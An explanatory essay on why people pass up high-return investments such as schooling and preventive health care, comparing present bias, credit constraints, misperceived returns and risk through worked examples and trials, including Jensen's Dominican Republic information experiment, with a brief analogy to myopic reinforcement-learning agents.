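# Credit constraints, missing information and risk as explanations of underinvestment, in people and in short-horizon AI

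## What is underinvestment, and which explanations compete?

Underinvestment means passing up an action whose later benefits, correctly measured, are worth more to the person than its cost. Economists use the word most often for schooling and preventive health care, which many people decline despite high estimated returns. In the Dominican Republic around 2001, 80 to 90 percent of young people completed primary school, but only about 25 to 30 percent completed secondary school. Workers who had finished secondary school earned over 40 percent more than those who had stopped after primary. Jensen, in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), calculates that at a 5 percent discount rate, completing secondary school raised the present value of lifetime earnings by more than 15 percent, even after subtracting direct costs and forgone wages.

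Low use of preventive health care is a similar puzzle, though the care costs much less. *Behavioral development economics* (Kremer, Rao and Schilbach, 2019) cites an estimate that treatment for intestinal worms brings private financial benefits worth $142 in present value. Yet 18 percent of parents bought the medicine when they were charged about $1 for it.

### Schooling and health care as investments

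*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) provides the standard way to think about such choices. Becker grouped schooling, on-the-job training, medical care and vitamins together as activities that raise a person's future real income by improving physical or mental abilities. Each has a cost now and benefits later. The cost of schooling includes fees and books, and also the earnings a student forgoes while in class, which are often the larger part. Becker also counted the monetary equivalent of non-monetary benefits, so the same arithmetic covers a year of better health.

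A benefit that arrives later is worth less than the same benefit today, because money in hand could earn interest. If C is the total cost, k₁, k₂ and so on up to kₙ are the extra earnings in each later year, and i is the market interest rate, then

net gain = k₁/(1+i) + k₂/(1+i)² + … + kₙ/(1+i)ⁿ − C.

Suppose one more year of school costs a sixteen-year-old $1,000, made up of $200 in fees and $800 in lost wages, and raises her earnings by $80 a year for forty years. At 5 percent interest, the extra earnings have a present value of about $1,373, a net gain of $373. For a fifty-five-year-old with ten working years left, the extra earnings from the same course would be worth only about $618 today, so he would lose money on it. This is one reason people go to school when they are young.

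The formula describes what an investment is worth, but a sixteen-year-old can act only on what she thinks it is worth. Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, complained that economists had assumed they knew how young people form these expectations and had collected almost no data on them. Without such data, an observer who sees only a student's choice cannot recover the decision rule that connects it to the return she perceives. A student who leaves school, for example, may care little about future earnings, or may care a great deal and believe that school adds nothing to them.

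### Four explanations, and the possibility that there is nothing to explain

Present bias is extra weight on the present over every later date. The usual model gives a payoff now a weight of 1 and a payoff x periods from now a weight of βδˣ. The discount factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which builds up evenly with delay. A β below 1 reduces the weight of all future payoffs by the same proportion. Kremer and colleagues report that estimates of β average between about 0.7 and 0.9 across studies. Suppose β is 0.7 and the sixteen-year-old spends whatever she earns in the year she earns it. On the day she has to enrol, the $1,373 shrinks to $961 and she doesn't go. A year earlier she intended to go, because both the cost and the benefits were in the future and β reduced them equally.

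This departure from one's own plan distinguishes present bias from steady impatience, where β equals 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). In February, virtually everyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 over eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 comes, most people would put the work off. A steadily impatient person might prefer either date but would make the same choice in February and on April 1.

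Steady impatience also fits the rest of people's behaviour badly. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If δ alone were responsible, the weight on a day one year away would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 365 times, or 0.026, and the person would care roughly forty times as much about now as about next year, which nobody does. Kremer and colleagues similarly argue that a constant discount rate high enough to explain why people in poor countries neglect short-run opportunities would imply that no one there holds on to land or gets an education.

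People who foresee their own present bias may want a commitment device, an arrangement by which they restrict or penalise their own later choices. Others do not foresee it, so they see no use for such a device and can put off a cheap vaccination day after day, sincerely believing that they will go tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, for tasks with an immediate cost, even a slight present bias can severely harm people who do not foresee it, whereas people who foresee it lose little.

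β applies to experiences, not payments. A student who could borrow freely against her future wages could enrol in a profitable year of school and still spend more this year than if she hadn't enrolled. However strong her present bias, it would give her no financial reason to refuse, and only the tedium of studying would still count against enrolling. Present bias over money can therefore reduce investment in schooling only if there is some limit on borrowing.

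A credit constraint is an inability to borrow, or to borrow cheaply, against future income. A lender cannot repossess an education as it can a car, and Becker added that courts frown on contracts that even resemble servitude. If the only willing lender charges 20 percent, interest on $1,000 is $200 a year, against a gain of $80. Abolishing fees would help less than one might expect, because the family must still live without the $800 wage, and Becker showed that forgone earnings are as hard to finance as tuition. He therefore expected wealthier families to invest more, and credit constraints to reduce large investments such as college more than small ones.

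Kremer and colleagues doubt that missing credit alone can explain why people pass up high returns for years, since a patient household could save up for the investment. The objection is persuasive for fertiliser or a shop's stock, which a household can buy a little at a time. It is weaker for schooling, because a teenager who spends ten years saving for secondary school loses ten years of the benefit. Becker thought this loss might be why economists stress borrowing problems so much when they discuss human capital.

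A third possible explanation is that people misperceive returns. The perceived return is what the decision maker believes an investment will yield, and the measured return is what researchers estimate from data on earnings or health. If the sixteen-year-old believes that another year of school would add $40 a year instead of $80, she puts its present value at about $686 and sensibly declines to pay $1,000. Such errors are easy to make. Over 70 percent of the Dominican students Jensen surveyed said they learned about earnings mainly from people they knew in their community, and in a small town where few adults have finished school, there may be nobody to learn from. Estimating the return is hard even with good data. Manski pointed out that young people who try to infer the value of school from their elders' lives face the same difficulties as professional econometricians, who still disagreed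 about method after thirty years of work.

Risk is another explanation. The $80 is an average, and it might combine a group who gain $160 a year with an equally large group who gain nothing. Risk aversion is a preference for a certain payoff over an uncertain one with the same average, and a family with no savings has good reason for it. Becker noted that people are uncertain how long they will live, how able they are, and what will happen to their trade in the decades before the investment pays off. Still, the spread of outcomes overstates the risk. Cunha, Heckman and Navarro (2005), in *Separating uncertainty from heterogeneity in life cycle earnings*, estimate that students can forecast about 60 percent of the variability in returns to schooling when they decide whether to go to college, so only the remainder is risk. Risk explains underinvestment in preventive health less naturally, because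 a vaccine or a bed net itself protects against bad luck.

All of this assumes that the measured return is right. It may be too high, in which case people who decline to invest may not be underinvesting. People who stay in school tend to be the ones who expected to profit from it, so their earnings may exaggerate what early leavers would have gained by staying. Economists call this the selection problem. If the true gain for the sixteen-year-old is $40 a year, her supposedly pessimistic belief is correct and she should go to work.

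Researchers can also miss costs. *Impacts and Determinants of Health Levels in Low-Income Countries* (Dupas and Miguel, 2016) describes public clinics in Udaipur, India, where spot checks found 45 percent of health staff absent, with no pattern to the absences. A parent might have to make twice as many trips as planned to get five free vaccinations. In the deworming case, the parent also pays the dollar while much of the benefit goes to the child, through later schooling and work.

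Kremer and colleagues do not think hidden costs can fully explain underinvestment in health. Demand for bed nets, water treatment, vitamins and deworming pills drops steeply when the price rises slightly. If households were weighing true costs against true benefits, very many of them would have to be almost exactly indifferent between buying and not buying, and for several unrelated products at once. That would be a strange coincidence. The argument is evidence against a purely rational account, but it does not identify which mistake or obstacle is responsible.

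### Why the cause matters, and how a trial can help to find it

The explanations call for different remedies. A loan helps a family that wants schooling and cannot pay for it, but a student who thinks school is worthless will not take the loan. She needs to know what people with more schooling earn, which is of little use to a family with no money. Insurance would reassure someone who fears a bad outcome. A commitment device suits someone who wants to invest but keeps putting it off, and knows it. Where the true return is low, money spent on any of these remedies is wasted, and persuading people to invest would leave them poorer.

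Ordinary behaviour seldom reveals which remedy fits. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did much to establish the present-bias model, warn that economists sometimes use it to explain behaviour that has other causes. For example, someone who buys snacks in small, expensive packets may be trying to limit how many they eat, or may repeatedly underestimate how many they will want. Specialists reading the same health experiments also disagree. Dupas and Miguel describe their view of present bias as "more nuanced and uncertain" than the one in an earlier survey by Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster.

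Researchers therefore often use randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who receives something, such as a loan, a price discount or a piece of information. Because chance alone decides, the people who receive it and the people who don't should be alike on average in wealth, ability, ambition and every other trait, including those nobody has measured. If their outcomes later differ by more than chance would produce, what was offered caused the difference. Comparing families who sought a loan with families who did not would not show that the loan caused a difference in schooling, because the borrowers may have been keener on school to begin with. The lottery can also pick whole schools or villages. Jensen, for example, had interviewers tell students at randomly selected schools what workers with more education earned. A randomised trial that gives one group facts and nothing else is called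 an information experiment.

A trial estimates only the average effect of a particular offer on particular people, and that average may combine a large effect on some with none on others. The treatment can also affect the comparison group. Vaccinating some children lowers infection among their unvaccinated neighbours, so a trial that compares the two groups will underestimate the effect. A remedy that works also doesn't rule out other causes. Information may raise enrolment among students who can afford to stay, while poverty keeps their classmates out. Dupas and Miguel note that economists design many of their experiments to test theories of behaviour, whereas medical trials more often test whether a treatment works under ideal conditions.

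### The same question for an AI system

Some of this vocabulary has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes actions and receives a reward, a number that scores its performance, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away counts for about 35; with γ at 0, it counts for nothing. γ is equivalent to δ, and the standard formula contains no β. Developers train a short-horizon, or myopic, AI system to maximise reward over one or a few steps, with no weight on what comes after. Such a system may neglect investments that bring rewards only later, including exploration, which means giving up some immediate reward to take an action for the information it will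 reveal. The missing weight on the future may fully explain that neglect, or the agent may also lack the resources to invest, have learned a wrong estimate of what investing would bring, or avoid actions with uncertain results.

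## Why do impatience, lack of cash, wrong beliefs and risk look alike?

Impatience, lack of cash, wrong beliefs and risk can each lead a person to turn down an investment that pays well. Each lowers what the investment is worth to her today relative to what it costs her today. Someone who sees her refuse learns only that the ratio of worth to cost is below 1.

### One condition and four ways to fail it

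Suppose she can put aside one unit of money this year and get back R units next year, so that R = 1.3 means a return of 30 percent. Let c₁ be what she spends on living this year and c₂ what she spends next year. Let u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, be the extra satisfaction she gets from spending one more unit when she already spends c. It falls as c rises, because another dollar matters less to someone who is already comfortable. She gains from investing the unit if

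βδ · E[R · u′(c₂)] > u′(c₁).

The right-hand side is the satisfaction she gives up now. The left-hand side is the satisfaction the return will give her next year, reduced by ordinary impatience (δ) and present bias (β). E is an average over everything she thinks might happen, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. R is therefore the return she perceives, which may differ from the return researchers measure.

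She should keep investing as long as the condition holds, until good opportunities run out or cutting back on living expenses hurts too much. Kremer and colleagues use this logic to show why it is odd that high returns go unused year after year. If a household could earn 50 percent a year and had a δ of 0.96, its consumption should grow by about 44 percent a year, which almost never happens.

Suppose utility is logarithmic, the same assumption that produces the 44 percent. Marginal utility is then 1/c, so doubling what she spends halves the value of one more unit. Let δ be 0.95 and the true average return 1.3, and suppose for now that she spends each year's income in that year.

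| Situation | Benefit divided by cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle: income of 200 in both years | 0.95 × 1.3 × 200/200 | 1.24 |
| Present bias: β = 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.95 × 1.3 × 200/200 | 0.86 |
| Lack of cash: income of 200 now and 400 next year, no borrowing | 0.95 × 1.3 × 200/400 | 0.62 |
| Wrong belief: she thinks R is 1.03 | 0.95 × 1.03 × 200/200 | 0.98 |
| Risk: R is 2.6 in good years (income 400) and 0 in equally likely bad years (income 100) | 0.95 × ½ × 2.6 × 200/400 | 0.62 |

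With no obstacle, she invests. In each of the other four situations she declines, although the investment still returns 1.3 on average. With the wrong belief she only narrowly declines, so a small correction would change her mind.

The woman who lacks cash is as patient as the woman who invests and has the same beliefs, but she will be twice as rich next year. A unit will therefore be worth half as much to her then as it is now, and a 30 percent return does not make up for that.

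Risk also works through timing, because the investment pays when she is already well off and fails when she is poor. If her income were 200 in every year, the same gamble on 2.6 or nothing would leave the ratio at 1.24, because staking one small unit adds almost no risk to her life. If the investment paid 2.6 in the bad years and nothing in the good ones, the ratio would be 2.47 and she would be eager to invest. Kremer and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that risk aversion discourages investments that do well when the household does well and encourages those that pay when times are hard.

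An economist who assumed steady consumption and correct beliefs would attribute all these refusals to present bias. To explain a ratio of 0.62, he would need a β of 0.5, even though the woman has no present bias. For the pessimist who expects a return of 1.03, he would infer a β of 0.79, which is well within the range that researchers usually estimate.

The condition applies to one small unit, but schooling comes in large pieces. Suppose the woman with 200 in both years must pay 100 at once or nothing. Her spending this year would fall by half, and with logarithmic utility she would refuse unless she got back about 215 next year. Even a patient, well-informed person with a steady income may therefore turn down a 30 percent return on a large sum that she would accept on a small one.

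### Why choices about money do not measure patience

One way to try to separate the explanations is to measure patience directly. Experimenters often do this by asking people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later, and varying the amounts to find where each person switches. Dean and Sautmann (2020) argue in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* that the switching point usually reflects the interest rate at which the person can borrow or save, rather than their patience.

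In their example, a person lives for two periods, earns 3 in each, has logarithmic utility and can borrow or save at zero interest. If her δ is 1, she spends 3 in each period. If her δ is ½, she borrows and spends 4 now and 2 later. An experimenter then offers her a small payment today or a slightly larger one next period. The impatient person cares half as much about the future, but because she is already spending more now, an extra unit now adds only half as much utility as an extra unit later, which exactly offsets her impatience. Both the patient and the impatient person therefore choose the larger, later payment. To recover δ, the experimenter would also have to know how much each person spends in each period and the shape of her utility function.

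The result holds whether or not she borrows against the experimental payment, as long as she has arranged the rest of her spending sensibly and judges the payment by what it will add. It fails if people bracket narrowly, that is, if they treat an experimental choice in isolation from the rest of their finances, as many experimenters have assumed they do.

Poor households seldom face a single interest rate. Dean and Sautmann suppose that a household uses its cheapest sources of money first, such as shop credit, before it takes a loan with interest, so each further unit costs more to borrow. A household that has just lost income will look impatient because it would have to borrow at a higher rate to get more money now. If people consider the experiment's payments separately from their other finances (narrow bracketing), or can borrow without limit at one rate, income and savings should not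 affect their choices between money now and money later. If they could neither borrow nor save, their choices should vary with income and emergencies but not with savings.

Dean and Sautmann tested these predictions on 1,013 households in Bamako, Mali, in 2012. In three consecutive weeks, the head of each household chose between 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) a week later and amounts from 50 to 400 francs immediately. Surveyors also recorded the week's income, spending and mishaps. They visited every week, so a later payment was no harder to collect than an immediate one.

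Households' choices changed with their finances. Dean and Sautmann measured impatience as the ratio of the later payment to the earlier one at the point where a household switched between them. This ratio averaged about 4.7. An illness, a theft or damage to property raised a household's ratio by about 0.28 compared with its own average. An extra $100 from sources it had little control over, such as rent or a repaid loan, lowered the ratio by about 0.41, a modest effect given that the median household earned $31 a week. Households also looked more patient in weeks when they added to their savings. Together, these results fit limited borrowing at rising cost and contradict narrow bracketing.

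Changing tastes could explain the same pattern if households that became more impatient also spent more and worked less. Measured impatience should then have been most closely linked to the income and spending that households control. Dean and Sautmann found the opposite, with almost no link to labour income, which people can increase when they need money. But they had not planned the breakdown by source before collecting the data, and the relation with total income was weaker.

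The level of measured impatience is harder to explain than the changes in it. On average, people chose immediate payment over 300 francs next week once the immediate offer reached roughly 155 francs, which implies an interest rate higher than any ordinary one. Dean and Sautmann suggest that some households doubted the surveyor would return, or found it a nuisance to borrow or save such small sums. The 238 people who took the earlier payment every time may also not have engaged with the question.

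Dean and Sautmann's argument also weakens a common test for present bias, which looks for people who choose the earlier payment when it is available today but are willing to wait when both payments are in the future. Someone who reverses this way once may only be short of money this week. Dean and Sautmann calculate that if people are more patient on average when both payments are in the future, they must be present-biased (β below 1), provided that conditions are stable and borrowing costs rise in the way the calculation assumes. In Bamako, impatient reversals were about as common as reversals in the other direction, so choices showed no present bias on average. The households may still be present-biased, because a limit on borrowing can hide present bias as well as imitate it.

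### Testing people before and after payday

The evidence from the Mali survey relies on the assumption that illness and theft struck households at random. For *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) instead randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the part of the study that measured patience, the before-payday group had a median bank balance 31 percent lower than the after-payday group, and its median spending over the previous week was 20 percent lower.

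About 1,060 participants divided $500 between two cheques, the later of which earned interest. When the sooner cheque was moved from four weeks away to the same day, people surveyed before payday increased the amount they put in it by $10.60 more than people surveyed after payday did. The usual interpretation would be that the before-payday group was more present-biased. But a lottery had decided who was surveyed before payday and who after, so only the timing of the survey could explain the difference.

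Both groups showed the same degree of present bias when they chose between a short survey soon and a longer one later. This suggests that being short of money had changed only the value of ready cash, and had not weakened self-control, as some psychologists argue it can. Among people with a credit card, payday's effect on the cheque choices was half as large and could have been chance. This evidence is weak, though, because the difference between cardholders and others was not statistically significant either. The two groups also took similar risks in gambles for money. These results concern a shortage that lasts a few days and that people know will end, and lasting poverty might affect them differently.

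*How Soon Is Now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2017) challenges the view that choices about money mainly reflect access to cash. The paper reports a similar experiment with 494 people in Nairobi, who received payments on their phones. Participants showed present bias, with an estimated β of 0.90 to 0.92, when same-day payments arrived at the end of the session, but almost none when the payments arrived at the close of business. People with tighter finances were no more present-biased than others. Most participants with substantial savings also passed up some chances to more than double their money in four weeks, which is hard to explain if they were comparing the experiment with outside interest rates.

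That last finding is good evidence that people do not fully fit an experiment into their wider finances. The lack of a link with tight finances is weaker evidence, because it comes from comparing different people. Dean and Sautmann instead followed the same household from week to week, since a household that faces high borrowing costs may respond by saving more. People may well treat an experiment's payments separately from their other money much of the time and still choose the earlier payment when they are short of cash.

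Researchers now routinely check whether a shortage of cash explains what looks like impatience. Anderberg, Cassidy and colleagues (2025), in *Intimate partner violence and women's economic preferences*, found that Ethiopian women who had recently suffered abuse chose earlier payments more often after an interviewer asked them to recall it. The result held when the researchers compared women interviewed before and after payday in one experiment, and when they looked at a randomly assigned cash transfer in another. It was clearest when even the earlier payment was two weeks away, a choice that a shortage of cash today should affect little.

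Spending also helps distinguish impatience from lack of cash. People give more impatient survey answers both when they become less patient and when they become poorer, but they spend more in the first case, if they have the money, and less in the second. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) applied this to the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. Households that felt the earthquake but suffered no damage gave more impatient answers than similar households nearby. They also spent 11 percent more on everyday consumption, whereas a loss of income would have reduced their spending.

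The method depends on excluding sudden needs. In Mali, households looked most impatient in weeks when they spent more, and Dean and Sautmann attribute this to expenses such as illness and repairs. Molnar and colleagues left out households with damaged homes for a related reason. Even so, the shaken households reported worse health, so they may have needed to spend more. The method also works only for people with savings to draw on, which rules out the households for whom lack of cash is the most plausible explanation.

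### Slow growth and fast discounting

Even when people have plenty of cash, their patience is hard to distinguish from their beliefs about returns. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a general reason, which it applies to animals, investors and learning machines. A reward worth waiting for grows with time, while the weight a person puts on it shrinks with delay. Its value to her is its size multiplied by that weight, so the value rises as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds her discount rate. She should collect it when the two rates are equal. For instance, if the reward grows by the same amount every year, its growth rate after t years is 1/t, so someone with a discount rate of 5 percent should collect it in year 20.

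The decision depends only on the difference between the investment's expected growth rate and the person's discount rate, so expecting slower growth leads to the same choices as discounting faster. A person who discounts at 8 percent turns down an investment that grows at 6 percent, and so does a person who discounts at 5 percent but wrongly believes that it grows at 3 percent. As Manski warned, telling them apart requires data on their beliefs.

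Risk can also look like impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt model an asset that fluctuates at random and show that a risk-averse person subtracts ησ²/2 from its average growth rate, where σ measures the fluctuations and η her risk aversion. With average growth of 8 percent, σ of 20 percent and η of 2, the deduction is 4 percentage points. An observer who knew the average growth rate but ignored the risk would overestimate her discount rate by 4 percentage points.

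The deduction can be much larger near subsistence. If a person needs a minimum amount to live on and gets satisfaction only from what she has above it, her aversion to risk rises steeply as she approaches the minimum. At 25 percent above it, she is five times as risk-averse as a rich person with the same tastes. Saving is also very painful when she spends close to the minimum, and standard methods would measure this as a very high discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt therefore urge experimenters to vary and measure how rewards grow, fluctuate and perish, separately from the chance that a person never collects them. They do not derive the β of the present-bias model, so their result does not show that present bias is an illusion.

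### What each explanation predicts

Changing one term in the condition and seeing who responds may separate the explanations when watching people choose cannot. The table shows the predicted effect of five offers on a person with only one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Loan | Cash grant | Information about returns | Insurance | Commitment device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | More investment, because the cost moves to later | More investment, if the grant is large enough | None | None | More investment, if she foresees the problem |
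| Lack of cash or credit | More investment | More investment, if the grant is large enough | None | None; a premium due now makes things worse | None; it may do harm |
| Perceived return too low | None, unless interest is below the perceived return | Little, if she can save elsewhere | More investment | None | None |
| Risk | Little or none, because she must repay in bad years too | Some, if she keeps it as a cushion | None, unless she overestimates the risk | More investment | None; it may do harm |

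Information and insurance are the clearest tests, because each acts mainly on one obstacle. In the worked example, telling the pessimist the truth raises her ratio from 0.98 to 1.24. In the risky case, an insurance policy that replaces a gamble between 2.6 and nothing with a guaranteed 1.3 raises the ratio from 0.62 to 1.54. This is higher than 1.24 because the investment now pays something in bad years, when she needs money most.

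A cash grant is much less informative. If each of the four women who declined received 125 now, all four ratios would rise above 1, because extra money makes each unit less valuable to them today and, in the example, investing is their only way to carry it into next year. A savings account that paid 5 percent would help to tell them apart. The pessimist would use it, since she expects only 3 percent from the investment, and the woman who fears risk would at first do the same. Researchers therefore learn more from grants when they also record where the money goes.

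Demand for a commitment device does not always match measured present bias. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes using such demand to tell temptation from uncertainty, since people who fear temptation should want to bind themselves, while people who discount the future because they are unsure of it should want flexibility. But in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), borrowers whose survey answers indicated present bias were no more likely than others to choose a structured repayment plan. These borrowers may not have foreseen their own behaviour. The survey questions were also about hypothetical payments of money, so they may have picked out people who were short of cash.

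### Two traps in reading a trial

Offering loans is an unreliable test for credit constraints, because a loan can also lead an impatient person to invest. The woman in the table with a β of 0.7 would not spend a unit of her own money. If she can borrow the unit at 10 percent, she pays nothing this year, and next year she receives 1.3 and repays 1.1. Because both sums lie in the future, β reduces them by the same proportion, so she accepts. A trial in which loans raise investment therefore shows that paying up front was an obstacle, but not whether people lacked the money or were unwilling to spend it.

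Present bias and lack of cash can also be stages of one process. Kremer and colleagues point out that present-biased people tend to run down their ready money, which leaves them short of cash. A grant would get such a person to invest once, but she might soon be short again. One way to separate the causes is to let people commit to an investment months ahead, with payment still due when the investment is made. People who know they are present-biased can use this offer, but people who will have no money when payment is due cannot.

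A person may also face two obstacles, so that removing only one doesn't change her decision. Suppose a woman earns 200 now and 400 next year, cannot borrow, and believes that the return is 1.03. Her ratio is 0.49. Correcting her belief raises it to 0.62, and a loan that evens out her spending raises it to 0.98. Both are still below 1, so she invests only if she gets the information and the loan together, which raise the ratio to 1.24. Separate trials of information and credit would each find no effect, and researchers might conclude that neither matters.

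Mild obstacles can mislead in the opposite direction. With a β of 0.85 and a perceived return of 1.2, the ratio is 0.97. Correcting the belief raises it to 1.05, and removing the present bias raises it to 1.14, so either remedy would succeed, and the problem it fixed would look like the cause. A trial can detect both patterns if it has four groups, offered one remedy, the other, both or neither. It needs many more participants than a trial of one remedy.

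## What happened when students were told what schooling pays?

Jensen's experiment in the Dominican Republic set out to change only the return that students perceived from schooling, and then followed their schooling for four years. He first had to find out what schooling paid, because no public data on earnings existed. In January 2001, his team surveyed 1,500 households in the country's thirty largest cities and towns. Men aged 30 to 40 who had finished only primary school earned an average of 3,180 pesos a month, while those who had finished secondary school and gone no further earned 4,479. The difference was 1,299 pesos (then about $78), or 41 percent.

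That April and May, interviewers visited 150 schools serving the same neighbourhoods and questioned fifteen randomly chosen eighth-grade boys at each, 2,250 in all. The boys were about 14 and in the last compulsory year, after which enrolment falls sharply. Jensen left out girls because most of those his team spoke to beforehand expected never to work for pay and would not guess what they might earn.

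Each boy said what he expected to earn between the ages of 30 and 40 if he stopped after primary school, secondary school or university. He then estimated what men of that age with each level of schooling currently earned across the country. The second question helps because a boy might know average wages and still expect less for himself, perhaps because his school is bad or employers discriminate by race.

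At about half the schools, chosen by lottery, the interviewer ended by reading a short statement. The boys heard that men with only primary schooling earned about 3,200 pesos a month, that men with secondary schooling earned about 4,500, or 41 percent more, and that men who went to university earned more still. The interviewer repeated the main figures, took questions, and explained that these were averages and did not predict what any one boy would earn. Boys at the other schools had the same interview without the statement. Jensen randomised whole schools because boys who heard the figures might well have passed them on to classmates.

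### What the boys believed

On average, the boys expected to earn 3,516 pesos a month with only primary school and 3,845 with secondary school. This perceived gain of 329 pesos, or 9 percent, was about a quarter of the measured gain. They overestimated what early leavers earn and underestimated what secondary graduates earn. About 42 percent thought secondary school would add nothing to their wages, although 12 percent expected more than the measured gain. They estimated an even smaller gain for other men, 287 pesos, so pessimism about their own prospects cannot explain the error.

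For a boy with these beliefs, leaving school was the better choice. Four years of secondary school meant giving up about 169,000 pesos in wages, at 3,516 pesos a month. In return, he expected to earn an extra 329 pesos a month from age 18 to 65, or about 186,000 pesos in total, so school would barely have paid even if he did not discount the future at all. At a 5 percent discount rate, the lost wages are worth about 150,000 pesos and the gain only 58,000, because most of the gain is decades away. Jensen calculates that a boy with average beliefs would have found secondary school worthwhile only at a discount rate of 0.5 percent or less, even if attending had been free.

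The boys may have been so wrong because they judged by the men who lived near them. If educated men who do well leave poor neighbourhoods, the educated men boys see there are the ones who did badly. In rich neighbourhoods, the few men with little schooling are likely to be unusually successful. Schooling then appears to pay less in both places than it does in the country as a whole. Jensen found some support for this explanation but could not rule out others.

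The claim that the boys were mistaken also depends on the 41 percent figure, which comes from a simple comparison of men who may differ in more than their schooling. Adjusting for other characteristics lowered the figure by about five percentage points. A method that used childhood distance from a school to isolate the effect of schooling gave an estimate 10 to 20 percent larger. However, a World Bank database that Jensen cites puts the Dominican gain at only 20 to 30 percent in the years that followed. If wages are the same at every age, secondary school pays at a 5 percent discount rate only when it raises earnings by more than about 24 percent, which is in the middle of that range. Even 20 percent is more than twice what the boys believed, so they very probably underestimated the return, but it is less certain that most of those who left school were underinvesting.

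### What the statement changed

Interviewers questioned the boys again four to six months later. Those who had heard the statement now thought, on average, that secondary school would raise earnings by 765 pesos a month, compared with 418 among the others. After adjusting for small initial differences, Jensen estimates that the statement raised the perceived gain by about 367 pesos. About 28 percent of the informed boys raised their estimate by at least 1,000 pesos, against 7 percent of the uninformed. Nearly half of the informed boys did not raise theirs at all.

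The table compares the cost and benefit of secondary school before and after the statement, in present values at a 5 percent discount rate. It leaves out fees and assumes wages are the same at every age. Teenagers usually earn less than men in their thirties, so staying in school probably cost somewhat less than the table shows.

| Wages used | Monthly wage without secondary school | Monthly gain from secondary school | Value of wages given up | Value of later gain |
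|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys' beliefs before the statement | 3,516 | 329 | 150,000 | 58,000 |
| Informed boys' beliefs months later | 3,230 | 765 | 137,000 | 136,000 |
| Household survey | 3,180 | 1,299 | 135,000 | 231,000 |

For the average informed boy, staying in school had gone from looking like a clear loss to looking like it would roughly break even. A change of that size should keep some boys in school without changing many others' decisions, and that is what happened. The next school year, 59 percent of the informed boys returned, compared with 55 percent of the uninformed. This difference is only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in twelve. Over four years, the informed boys completed 0.20 more years of schooling on average, which is statistically significant. Of the informed boys, 32 percent finished secondary school, compared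 with 30 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

The weak result for completion matters because the 41 percent gain went to men who finished. Spread evenly over the four years, it is about 8 percent a year. If employers pay mainly for the diploma, a boy who stays one extra year and then leaves will gain much less than that.

Misreporting is unlikely to explain the extra schooling. Schools confirmed the boys' accounts in 97 percent of cases at the first follow-up and 91 percent at the last. The effect would no longer be significant if, among the boys whose accounts were not confirmed, every informed boy had dropped out at once and every uninformed boy had graduated, but Jensen saw no reason to expect that pattern. He also checked enrolment at thirty schools where the interviewers had not questioned anyone that spring. Boys there returned at about the same rate as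 the uninformed boys, so merely being asked about future wages seems to have made little difference.

We can be less sure that the higher perceived return caused the response. The interviewers may have encouraged the boys who heard the statement, or the figures may have made the boys more certain of what school would pay, in which case part of the response came from lower risk. When Jensen looked only at boys whose perceived gain had risen by less than 1,000 pesos, he found little effect on schooling. This is consistent with the higher perceived return causing the response, but his estimates are too imprecise to show that these boys responded less than the rest.

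Beliefs were also only one of the obstacles. Among the uninformed boys, those who expected 1,000 pesos more from secondary school were about nine percentage points more likely to finish it, after allowing for income, age, school performance and the father's education. Raising everyone's perceived gain by 1,000 pesos would close the gap with the measured return, but on that estimate about 60 percent would still not finish. The statement is attractive because it costs little. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports 0.23 extra years of schooling for every $100 spent. The Dominican government later took up the idea, and *Incentives, Information, and Reminders for Bureaucrats* (Agte, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports that a much larger trial with classroom videos reduced dropout by 3 percentage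 points.

### Why did the poorer boys not respond?

The effect of the statement differed sharply by income. Jensen split the boys at the median household income per person and estimated the effect for each half.

| Effect of the statement | Poorer half | Less poor half |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived monthly gain from secondary school | +344 pesos | +386 pesos |
| Returned to school the next year | +0.6 points | +7.2 points |
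| Finished secondary school | −1 point | +5.4 points |
| Years of schooling completed | +0.04 | +0.33 |

The poorer and less poor boys revised their beliefs by about the same amount, but only the less poor boys stayed in school longer. A credit constraint would produce this pattern. The poorer boys may have learned that secondary school was worth more than they had thought but still been unable to replace the wages their families needed. Jensen concludes that poverty and credit constraints play at least some role, and suggests combining information with lower fees or financial support.

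The trial was not designed to compare income groups. Jensen could not run a separate lottery within each group because the first interviews took place at schools, and he learned what families earned only when his team interviewed parents in the autumn. Within each half, informed and uninformed boys were similar on the traits he measured, so the comparison is probably fair. But the difference between the two halves is statistically significant only for years of schooling.

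The poorer boys also started out more pessimistic, expecting a gain of 231 pesos a month before the statement, compared with 417 among the less poor. Adding the effects in the table raises these expected gains to about 575 and 803. On the same assumptions as before, a boy who expects to earn 3,230 pesos without secondary school needs a gain of about 774 to break even at a 5 percent discount rate. On average, the less poor boys would have just passed that point, while the poorer boys would have remained well below it. So a similar rise in beliefs could have had different effects even if nobody had been short of money.

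Jensen doubts that this possibility explains the result. Perceived returns were less closely related to later schooling among the poorer boys, as one would expect if lack of money kept even boys who expected high returns out of school. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so this possibility remains open.

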